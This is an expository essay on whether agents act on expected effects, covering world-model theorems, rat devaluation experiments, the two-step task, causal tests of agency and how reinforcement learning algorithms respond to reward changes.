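Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can play perfectly by dividing the number of matches by four and taking the remainder. (If there is no remainder, the position is lost against a perfect opponent, and any move will do.) With 1,000,001 matches, the rule gives "take one". It replaces a table with a million entries, but it doesn't describe the opponent's replies, or even who wins. If the game changes so that whoever takes the last match loses, the rule fails. With five matches left, it takes one and the opponent takes three, leaving the first player the last match.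 To adapt a program that searches ahead, we would only need to swap "win" and "lose".

Adlam and colleagues could reply that most of life is less tidy than a pile of matches, and that no such shortcut exists for a system that must cope with new environments and new goals. That is plausible, but it is a different argument, because it relies on the variety of the tasks and not just on the size of the table. They cite two theorems that make this kind of argument precise.

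### Agents that adapt to changes in the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it can adapt to changes without further practice. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

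The theorem concerns a single decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. It makes three main assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility, but none of the environment's variables that matter to that utility.
- No single policy is best for every way the environment could be.
- Someone tells the agent how the environment has changed, and its expected utility then falls short of the best possible by at most δ. This must hold for every "local" change, which sets or transforms a variable without regard to the others, and for every random mixture of such changes.

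Suppose an observer knows the agent's utility function and its policy after each change. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such problems, the observer can work out the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that influence the utility. If δ is 0, the reconstruction is exact. Otherwise, the observer may miss some weak causal links, and the error in each probability has an upper bound that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies that do well after such changes.

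The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Take the two-door robot, for which room A is worth 10, room B is worth 4 and a shut door is worth 0. We want to know how likely the latch is to work in damp air. Call this probability p, and suppose it is 0.3. We tell the robot that with probability q we have made the air damp, and that otherwise we have forced the latch open. The advantage of going left over going right is

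q × (10p − 4) + (1 − q) × (10 − 4)

The robot goes left when q is low and right when q is high. The advantage is zero at q = 0.6/(1 − p), which is about 0.857. An observer who sees the robot switch there can solve for p and get 0.3, without examining the latch or the robot's circuits. In dry air the latch may work well enough that the robot already prefers the left door. Forcing the latch open would then never make the robot switch, so we instead tell it that with probability q we have made the air dry, and that otherwise we have forced the latch shut. If p is now the chance that the latch works in dry air, the advantage of going left is 10pq − 4. If the robot switches at q = 0.8, the observer can work out that p is 0.5, and so that damp air makes the latch worse. The full proof uses many such switches to work back from the utility through all of its causes. Richens and Everitt also tested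 the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and found that it could recover the causal structure from the agent's decisions.

The first assumption limits what the result means for choice. It fits tasks such as classifying an image, where the answer doesn't alter the image, but it excludes most of what reinforcement learners do, as well as chess, where every move changes the board. The recovered model describes how parts of the environment affect one another, whereas the choice criterion requires predictions of what the agent's own actions would cause. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to actions that change the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, makes this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under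 mediation*.

### Agents that achieve many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do allow actions to change the environment's state. They vary the agent's goals but keep the same environment. It has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.

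A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For a given history and goal, the agent's policy always returns the same action. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate P̂ from the policy alone, with

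|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on all goals up to depth 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible gives an estimate within 0.071 if it keeps to that level on all goals up to depth 1,001. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

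The proof treats the agent like someone placing bets. Suppose the left door opens half the time, and the robot's goal is: "Either press button A and then have the left door open at most k times in ten attempts, or press button B and then have it open more than k times in ten attempts." The robot can't influence the latch, so the best it can do is pick the likelier side of the bet. The chance that the door opens at most four times is 0.377, and the chance of at most five is 0.623. A perfect robot therefore presses B for every k up to 4 and A from 5 upwards. The switch happens at the median number of openings, so we can infer that the door opens about half the time. A hundred attempts would give a finer estimate. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, and the bound allows for this.

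This method needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, for myopic agents, which pursue only goals that must come true immediately after their first action, even a perfect policy for all such goals places no limits on any of the probabilities. If every action in an environment has the same effects, for example, any policy is optimal for immediate goals, whatever the probabilities are, so no policy can rule out any value. A myopic robot only has to know which door is more likely to lead to room A, not how likely either door is to do so. This supports the objection to Adlam and colleagues, at least for immediate outcomes, because a system can always take the best action without having learned how probable its effects are.

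Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. But all of these agents planned with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from the behaviour of a system that has one, but not what the method would find in a system built without one.

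*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and agents that act partly at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) qualifies it for agents that are not competent at all the goals they could reach. Such an agent's policy can also perform well in a different model of the environment, so watching the policy isn't enough to identify the true probabilities. The paper argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only around a few critical transitions, such as bottlenecks, and gives guarantees for those parts of the model. On this account, a robot's policy might reveal a lot about a door it must pass through but very little about the rest of the building.

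### Extracting a model, storing one and consulting one

"The agent has a world model" can mean that an observer could extract a model from the agent's policy, that the agent stores a model, or that it consults a model when it acts. The choice criterion requires the agent to consult a model, but both theorems establish only that an observer could extract one.

This is still a substantial result. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's older theorem, from 1970, is famous for the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that it only shows, under strong assumptions, that a good regulator has a deterministic policy, which could be the same action in every state, as with the robot wired to turn left. The newer theorems also go beyond the representation theorems, which can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.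 They recover how the environment actually works, because they assume that the agent succeeds in it.

Whether the agent stores a model depends on what we mean by storing. Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, and in that sense the agent does store one. In the same sense, an almanac that lists a town's sunrise and sunset times for every day of the year stores the town's latitude. An astronomer could work out the latitude from the times, but it isn't printed anywhere, and changing it would mean changing hundreds of entries. The robot that stores 0.5 for the latch, by contrast, has a single number that it uses whenever the latch matters. The theorems don't distinguish between a robot like this and one like the almanac.

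They can't show that an agent consults a model either, because they start from its policy, and a table can have the same policy as a planner. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. The proof needs about one bet for each value of k, so with a hundred attempts per transition, a table of the right first moves from a given starting state has about 200,000 entries. Another 400 entries, one for each pair of present state and destination, can guide the agent back for each attempt. An ordinary phone could hold this table. It would be competent at all the goals used in the proof, and an observer could extract an accurate model from it, but it would act only by looking up the next move.

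Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their theorem proves the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", such as for planning. The version in the conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is arguably more accurate than "need", provided that a table can contain a model too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. In that broad sense, the chess table contains a world model, since its moves carry information about the rules of chess. The table still plays the move written beside the position, and would continue to do so if those rules changed.

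## What tests show that a system acts on expected effects?

The searching chess program and the table copied from it play the same moves until somebody changes the rules. An observer who can't look inside a system can therefore learn something about how it works by changing its circumstances and watching what it does. Animal psychologists built their tests on this idea because they couldn't tell from a rat's brain whether the rat was acting on expected effects.

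Edward Thorndike started the argument in the 1890s by shutting cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a string or pressed a lever. The cats clawed and bit at everything until something worked, and over repeated trials they got out faster. According to *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008), Thorndike thought that a good result strengthens the link between a situation and a movement, but that the result itself is not part of what the cat learns. On this view, a trained cat is a situation-action machine whose rules change with reward.

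Edward Tolman thought that animals expect particular outcomes. His laboratory let rats run a maze nine times for bran mash, then on the tenth run put sunflower seed, which they like less, in the goal box. On the eleventh run, the rats were slower. This suggests that they had expected the mash, but Thorndike's followers could explain the result without expectations, since finding a poor reward on the tenth run could have weakened the habit of running. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change what the outcome is worth without letting the animal perform the action and receive the changed outcome.

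### Dickinson's two conditions

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues call an action goal-directed if it depends both on what the action brings about and on what that outcome is now worth. *Hierarchical Action Control* stresses that both conditions must hold. A habit is a response that the situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

These conditions match the two factors in the expected utility formula, P(outcome given action) and U(outcome). An experimenter can change either factor without changing the other. In the two-door problem, a worse latch changes the probability of reaching room A, and a fire in room A changes the utility of reaching it.

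To test the sensitivity to what an action brings about, experimenters weaken the link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure, called contingency degradation. An animal learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then also delivers pellets when the animal hasn't pressed, and the animal presses less. What matters is the difference that pressing makes:

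P(pellet given press) − P(pellet given no press)

Suppose a pellet arrives in 5 per cent of the seconds in which the rat presses and in none of the others, so the difference between the two probabilities is 0.05. If the experimenter starts delivering pellets in 5 per cent of the other seconds too, the difference falls to 0, and pressing no longer gets the rat any extra pellets.

A stricter test cancels the food whenever the animal responds. Blaisdell reports an experiment by Peter Holland (1979) in which rats learned to approach the food tray during a tone that signalled food. They learned to do this even when approaching during the tone cancelled the food. So they weren't doing it for its effect, though it looks like a sensible way to get food.

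Both procedures let the animal experience the new arrangement while it can still respond. A rat that stops pressing may have learned that pressing has no use, or it may have gradually lost a habit that no longer benefits it. Changing the outcome's value separately from pressing avoids this ambiguity.

### Spoiling the reward

Outcome revaluation, the standard test of sensitivity to value, has three steps:

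1. The animal learns to perform an action for a certain outcome.
2. Away from the action, the experimenter changes what the outcome is worth to the animal.
3. The animal gets the chance to act again, but the action now produces nothing.

The last step is essential because, if the lever still delivered the spoiled food, the rat could learn from each new taste of it. When no food arrives, any immediate difference between this rat and one whose food is still good must come from what they learned earlier.

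Adams and Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981, and *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate the pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Over several pairings they came to eat fewer pellets. A control group also had both pellets and illness, but at separate times. When the lever came back without any pellets, the first group pressed it less than the controls, even though pressing had never brought them a pellet they disliked.

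Illness might make a rat less active in general, so Colwill and Rescorla (1985) gave each rat two actions. For example, pressing a lever earned sugar solution and pulling a chain earned pellets. They then followed one reward with a mild toxin, and the rats cut back on the action that had earned that reward but not on the other. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) got a similar result without making rats ill. Their rats had one lever for a salty solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one. After an hour of free access to one flavour, they pressed less on the lever that had produced it. The rats must have learned which action led to which food, since a general loss of appetite would have affected both actions.

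Revaluation can also fail for reasons unrelated to habit. Balleine and Dickinson found that a single pairing of sucrose with illness did not reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted the sucrose again and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla found a reduction in responding without this second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the action was to the reward, because in their earlier studies rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the sucrose.

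They tested this on 16 thirsty rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sucrose as the reward, half the rats were injected with lithium chloride at once and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected at once performed the action closest to the reward less often than the other group, but the earlier action just as often. In a further experiment, some rats tasted the sucrose again before the test, and they also performed the earlier action less often than rats that had tasted water.

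Balleine and colleagues concluded that different processes control the two actions. The action closest to the reward is open to Pavlovian influence, which comes from associations between events, regardless of what the action achieves. The earlier action depends on how good the reward was when the rat last experienced it. If they are right, a rat that keeps pulling the chain may still be acting on the value of the sucrose, but using an outdated estimate.

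### The trouble with producing habits

In a study reported in 1982, Adams trained rats to press a lever until they had earned either 100 or 500 rewards, then spoiled the food in the same way. In the unrewarded test, the rats with 100 rewards pressed less than controls, but those with 500 pressed about as much. *Investigating habits* also describes reduced pressing in moderately trained animals. The usual explanation is that behaviour starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with repetition.

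Later results with rats have been less consistent. Corbit, Chieng and Balleine (2014) found that rats were still goal-directed after 16 sessions of pressing a lever. In another experiment, overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward but pulled a chain less. Dickinson's own explanation involves more than repetition. He argues that an animal that presses at a high and constant rate rarely experiences what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of the difference that pressing makes. In an experiment consistent with this idea, preschool children who had practised two actions for two different video clips avoided the action for the clip they were tired of, while children who had practised only one action at a time did not.

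Habits have been much harder to produce in adults by training them for longer. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) let people press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews three later studies that failed to find this difference. In two of them, most people in both groups kept pressing for the unwanted snack. The researchers who ran those two concluded that one day was already enough to form a habit.

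Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. A participant who is full may keep pressing keys to earn crisps for later, or because there is nothing else to do. So the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned real money. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 completed two blocks of training in one day and 52 completed twelve blocks over three days. Participants then saw a message saying that one of the two treasures would now cost them money.

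Both groups sharply reduced their pressing for the treasure that had turned bad, and extra training made no significant difference. A statistical method that sorted people by how much they had adjusted placed 31 of the 55 briefly trained people (56 per cent) and 40 of the 52 overtrained people (77 per cent) in the more responsive group. If practice creates habits, a smaller share of the overtrained people should have been in that group. People who rated the devalued treasure as less unpleasant also adjusted less, and a reanalysis of the two earlier datasets found the same pattern for snacks. The correlations are modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so failed devaluation may not account for every apparent habit. But they are a good reason not to classify a person as habitual on the basis of one test.

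Adults can still have habits. In experiments by Hardwick and colleagues, people reverted to a trained response when they had to respond very quickly, but responded correctly when they had more time. In an unhurried laboratory task, people probably notice the habit and override it.

### The two-step task

Revaluation usually gives one measurement per subject, since the experimenter can spoil the food only once. Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a game that runs a similar test on every round. Seventeen people chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen with a probability of 0.7 and to the other symbol's with a probability of 0.3. On the second screen they made another choice, which either paid out or didn't, and the chances of a payout drifted slowly throughout the game.

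The revealing rounds are those in which an unusual transition leads to a win. Suppose the left symbol usually leads to a green screen and the right symbol to a pink one, and a player values both screens at 0.5. The player picks left, unexpectedly lands on pink, wins, and raises the value of pink to 0.6. Someone who plans with a model of the game now calculates

- left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
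- right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and switches to right, although it was left that led to the win. Someone who simply repeats whatever was followed by a reward picks left again. Planning of this kind is called model-based, and learning from reward without predictions is called model-free.

The players' choices showed signs of both methods. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a model-free learner, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition was a usual one, as it would for a planner. Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix the two methods. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, connected the game to the older devaluation test by showing that people who relied more on a model while learning were also more sensitive to devaluation afterwards.

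Both halves of the conclusion are open to doubt. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that people given more detailed instructions made almost entirely model-based choices. They also showed that a pure planner with a mistaken idea of the game can look like a mixture. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation that some model-free strategies can look like planning. For example, a player could follow a rule of repeating a choice after a win if the transition was usual, switching if it was unusual, and doing the opposite after a loss. This rule produces the pattern expected of a planner, but the player never predicts anything. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, treats sensitivity to transitions and outcomes as evidence of planning by simulation. That evidence is much stronger when the player has had no opportunity to learn such a rule.

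### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal counterpart to the rat experiments in causal modelling. It turns the causal definition of agents mentioned earlier into a test of whether a system would change its policy if its actions had other effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size would be the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

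Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it was heading with a probability of only 0.75. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

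and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse find out over many rounds. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese starts heading left. It would also do so if the cheese stayed put and the ice got so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish a variable, such as where the mouse ends up on one occasion, from its mechanism, which is the general way that variable depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule is a mechanism, and so is the slipperiness of the ice. Let R be the decision rule and M some other mechanism. R responds to M if, with every other mechanism fixed,

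P(R given do(M = m)) ≠ P(R given do(M = m′))

for some pair of settings m and m′. In effect, we change how one part of the world works and look for a change in the rule, not just in a single action.

A system can respond to a change without acting on expected effects, as when heat changes how a machine operates, so the procedure repeats the test with the action disconnected from everything it affects. A mouse that adapts to get the cheese has no reason to adapt once its movements make no difference. Another check identifies the goal. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

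If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat set to 20 degrees will leave it running as the room gets colder, because its rule is still "on below 20 degrees". A different heater or a draughtier room wouldn't change the rule either, so by this procedure the thermostat isn't an agent.

The thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to switch on above 20 degrees, so the rule responds to how the heater works. If the switch had not been connected to the heater, they would have had no reason to prefer one rule to the other, so the response also passes the check. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learners. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment,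 but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer changes.

The designers' prediction explains the thermostat's rule, but a process can adapt without predicting anything. In a later post on causality and agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow Dennett's scale of creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. A species evolves warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. Both kinds of adaptation fit the causal definition if the system includes whatever did the adapting. So meeting the definition shows that a behaviour exists because of its effects, but not whether anything compared those effects in advance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, which would bring the causal test closer to the rat experiments.

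The guarantee that the procedure finds the right agents also depends on strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. A real mouse might not notice that the cheese had moved. If we leave the cheese out of the model, the procedure identifies being on the right as the mouse's goal.

### What a pass or a failure can prove

Suppose a robot has always gone left for room A. We show it that a fire has made room A worth only 2, and return it to the doors. If it still goes left, that counts against the idea that it works out the value of going left from the value of room A. But this inference holds only if the robot registered the damage, unlike the rats that hadn't tasted the sucrose again, and if room A is now worth less to it, unlike the snack that people wanted for later.

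The system may also fail the test in only part of what it does. Someone who sets out for the shop and absent-mindedly drives to the office has followed a familiar series of turns without checking each one, but may still have chosen to go out by comparing it with staying at home. Similarly, a robot might choose a whole route by its expected effects and then follow it without checking again. A test halfway along the route would then make the robot seem to act only from habit.

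A pass is harder to interpret. Suppose a programmer gives the robot the rule "if room A has burned, go right; otherwise go left". The robot passes with no new experience, although it only looks up an answer. Other systems store where each action usually leads and combine this with the current values. These also pass, but may fail if someone reroutes a corridor further along (see the next section). A robot could also pass by avoiding anything it associates with burned rooms, without comparing left and right.

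Experimenters can make a pass more convincing by testing many changes that the system has not met before. If each of ten rooms can be worth any of ten amounts, there are 10^10 combinations. A table would need an entry for each one, whereas a robot that calculates needs only the ten current values and a record of where its actions lead. If the robot chose well when tested on a few hundred random combinations, a memorised table would be a poor explanation, although the robot could still be using a clever shortcut.

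Changing probabilities can reveal how much information a system has, as well as whether it responds. Richens and Everitt turned their switching-point argument into an algorithm that picks the mixing probability q at random many times and counts how often the system gives each answer. The damp-latch robot from the previous section goes left whenever q is below about 0.857, so in 1,000 draws it would go left about 857 times. The experimenter could use that count to calculate how reliable the latch is in damp air.

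### Applying the tests to artificial systems

An artificial system is easier to test than a rat because an experimenter can restore it to an earlier state and repeat the test with a different change. The experimenter also doesn't have to guess whether it is hungry. Even so, much of the work has applied the distinctions by argument rather than by experiment. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes that a high degree of goal-directedness requires separate representations of what outcomes are worth and of how they depend on actions. Dung contrasts this with habitual control, in which a system learns the values of the actions themselves. On this account, we can sometimes usefully describe a system as pursuing a goal even when it has only habitual control.

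Kenton and colleagues apply their causal test to a recommendation system trained to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not actual clicks. This design was meant to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers might fit the user model to records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. In that case, if recommendations influenced people differently, the records would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the trained policy. By this test, the policy then adapts to how it influences people. The analysis uses a diagram and doesn't require running the system.

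Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) ran one of the animal tests on a neural network with a memory. They trained it by a model-free method on many rounds of a two-step task, then froze its connections. The frozen network still showed the model-based pattern of tending to switch after a win that followed an unusual transition. It could do this because its memory carried information from one round to the next. A network can therefore adapt to recent events after training has stopped, rather than behaving like a fixed habit. But this network had practised the task at length, so it could have learned either to simulate the transitions or to follow a rule like "switch after an unusual win", and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

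## Which reinforcement learners evaluate actions by their effects?

Nobody can read a rat's learning rule off its brain, but engineers write the learning rules of artificial systems themselves. For the standard algorithms of reinforcement learning, we therefore know what the program computes when it acts, at least in simple versions that keep their numbers in tables. (A large neural network trained by the same rules may compute more than the rules require, which a later section takes up.)

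*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes the setting these algorithms share. At each step the learner observes the state of its environment, performs an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the next state, which depends partly on the action. Its task is to maximize total reward over a series of steps, so an action that brings no immediate reward may still be the right one if it leads to a state from which the learner can get more reward later.

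Suppose a robot has made many trips through our two doors. Both doors always open, room A gives a reward of 10 and room B gives 4, and the robot has learned to go left. We now carry it into room A, where it finds that the reward has dropped to 0, and put it back in front of the doors. This is the outcome revaluation test from the experiments with rats, and the main algorithms respond to it differently.

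### Probabilities without scores

A policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest version, REINFORCE, uses the rule

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a given s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, R for the reward, α for a small step size, and π(a given s) for the probability the policy gave the action it took. The symbol ∇ denotes the direction in which changing θ raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The rule therefore makes an action more likely after a positive reward, and larger rewards produce larger changes.

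Suppose the robot has one number for each door, x for the left and y for the right, and goes left with probability e^x / (e^x + e^y). Both numbers start at 0, so it goes left half the time. With a step size of 0.1, a trip to room A raises x by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 and lowers y by the same amount, so the probability of going left rises to 73 per cent. If the robot had gone right instead, its reward of 4 would have raised the probability of going right to 60 per cent. Each trip makes the robot more likely to choose the same door again, but a trip through the left door has a larger effect, so the robot usually ends up going left.

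When this robot acts, it only draws a door at random, using the current probabilities. The numbers x and y don't estimate how good the doors are. They keep moving apart as long as the left door is rewarded, even though room A's value stays at 10.

The discovery in room A changes neither number, so the robot goes left as often as before. Under this rule, going left and receiving 0 doesn't change its behavior either, because a reward of 0 makes the whole update 0. Its behavior changes only when it happens to go right and receives 4. Practical versions subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of recent rewards, so that a 0 after a run of 10s makes going left less likely, but the robot still has to go left and receive that 0 first.

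### One stored number for each action

Q-learning stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate by a fraction α of the temporal difference error, which is

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the best action there according to the current estimates. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the program acts, it looks up the stored value of each available action and usually takes the action with the highest value. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind combined this method with a deep neural network in a system called DQN, which reached human-level scores on Atari video games.

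Our robot starts with Q(left) = 10 and Q(right) = 4. What it finds in room A changes the value it has stored for being in room A, but Q(left) belongs to a different state, the one in front of the doors, and stays at 10. With a step size of 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1), its next trips go like this:

- first trip: it goes left, and Q(left) becomes 10 + 0.5 × (0 − 10) = 5
- second trip: 5 is still more than 4, so it goes left again, and Q(left) becomes 5 + 0.5 × (0 − 5) = 2.5
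- third trip: it goes right

So the robot goes left twice more for a reward it has already seen disappear. The delay grows with distance, because each trip passes the change back only one step. If a corridor separates the left door from room A, the robot goes left four more times, and these trips leave Q(left) at 10, 7.5, 5 and 3.125. In the simulations in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), model-free learners likewise kept returning to a reward's old location for many episodes after it had moved.

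The same slow mechanism also lets Q-learning find good sequences of actions. As Butlin explains, a high reward first raises the value of the action just before it. The next time the learner reaches the point where it can take that action, the action's higher value raises the value of the action that led there. The learner can therefore come to prefer an action with a small immediate reward because of what it makes available later.

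### Stored expectations of where actions lead

In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed a method called the successor representation, which separates where the learner will go from what it will find there. *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) derives it from the definition of value as a long-run sum of rewards:

V = r + γBr + γ²B²r + … = Mr

The list r gives the reward in each state, and B gives the probability of moving from one state to another under the current policy. M adds up all the future steps, so each of its entries is the expected number of visits to one state after starting from another, with later visits discounted. The learner doesn't have to compute this sum. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) notes that the learner can learn M by the same kind of rule as Q-learning, using errors in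 predicting states instead of rewards.

Suppose the robot stores such expectations for each door. It expects going left to lead to one visit to room A and none to room B, and going right to lead to the reverse. The value of going left is 1 × 10 = 10, and the value of going right is 1 × 4 = 4. When the robot finds that room A is worth 0, it changes one entry in r, and the value of going left drops to 1 × 0 = 0 without another trip. The robot goes right at once, as a planner would.

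A change in the building can still mislead the robot. Suppose room A's reward is 10 again, and the corridor again connects the left door to room A. Someone then reroutes the corridor to an empty cupboard. We put the robot in the corridor and let it walk to the cupboard until it has learned the new route, then return it to the doors. Its expectations for the corridor are now correct, but it hasn't gone left since the change, so its expectations for going left still include one visit to room A. It scores left at 10 and goes left. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this happens because the successor representation replaces information about individual transitions with their totals. A planner that stores "left leads to the corridor" and "the corridor leads to the cupboard" as separate facts can combine them, but the individual transitions can't be recovered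 from a total.

The learner can also misjudge actions after some changes in reward, because its totals are correct only if it keeps behaving as it did. Suppose the corridor leads to two rooms, A with a reward of 3 and C with nothing, and the robot has always picked A. Room B has a reward of 4, so the robot goes right. If we then show it that room C contains a reward of 10, it should go left and enter C. But its stored expectations for going left include a visit to A and none to C, so it still scores left at 3.

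People show traces of both methods. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which one chain of states led to $10 and another to $1. In one condition, the two amounts were then swapped. In another, the middle states now led to the opposite endings. Participants saw these changes without revisiting the beginnings of the chains. They adjusted better to the swapped amounts, as expected if they used a successor representation, but they also adjusted somewhat to the swapped routes, which the standard version can't do.

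*Predictive representations* (2024) reports further evidence against the idea that people plan with a full model and merely learn new amounts faster than new routes. When a change in rewards alone also changed the best choice partway along, as with room C, people did about as badly as they had with new routes. A planner that learned amounts quickly should have found this easy. The 2019 paper offers a different explanation for the partial success with new routes. Its learner also tracks how its expectations are related, so correcting one can correct others without simulated trips.

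### Simulating before acting

Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, learns Q-values and a world model at the same time. Between real steps, it picks a remembered state and action, uses the model to predict the reward and the next state, and applies the Q-learning update as if the step had really happened. After our robot finds room A worthless, two simulated trips through the left door bring Q(left) down from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5. The robot goes right on its first real trip if it has time for both simulated trips before it returns to the doors, and left otherwise. Simulated trips also let it adapt to the rerouted corridor.

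When Dyna acts, though, it compares stored numbers, as a Q-learner does, and doesn't consult its model. It resembles the earlier robot that chose on Monday and followed the stored result all week, except that Dyna's calculation is spread over many small updates, none of which compares the two doors. Dyna meets the choice criterion only if we count the simulation and the later comparison as one process.

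Butlin gives R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, as an example of a learner that does use its model to choose actions. R-Max keeps one table of where each action leads from each state and another of the reward in each state. Before every action, it adds up the predicted rewards for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. If the sequences are long enough to reach the rooms, R-Max switches doors immediately after either change.

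An exhaustive calculation is hopeless in chess or Go, where the number of sequences grows too fast. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which the company presented in 2017, searches selectively. The program has the rules of the game, so it can predict the board after any move exactly. It also has a neural network that estimates, for any position, how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The search runs through many simulated continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

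Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where P is the network's first impression of the move, N(s) and N(s, a) count how often the search has visited the position and tried the move, and c is a number that sets how much to explore. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. It goes by the same letter as the stored values in Q-learning, but AlphaZero computes it during the search. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the averages of the moves that led there. In match play it then makes the move it has tried most often, which is nearly always one with a high average.

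AlphaZero clearly predicts, scores and selects. But it also relies on stored judgements like a Q-learner's, since its search usually stops long before the end of the game. These judgements can be out of date even when the world model is correct. Suppose the robot looks only one step ahead and finds the corridor behind the left door, which has a stored value of 10. It goes left, even though its world model correctly shows room A as empty. Similarly, if the rules of chess changed so that the checkmated player won, AlphaZero could score moves correctly near the end of a game, where its search reaches checkmate, but in the opening it would rely on evaluations it had learned under the old rules.

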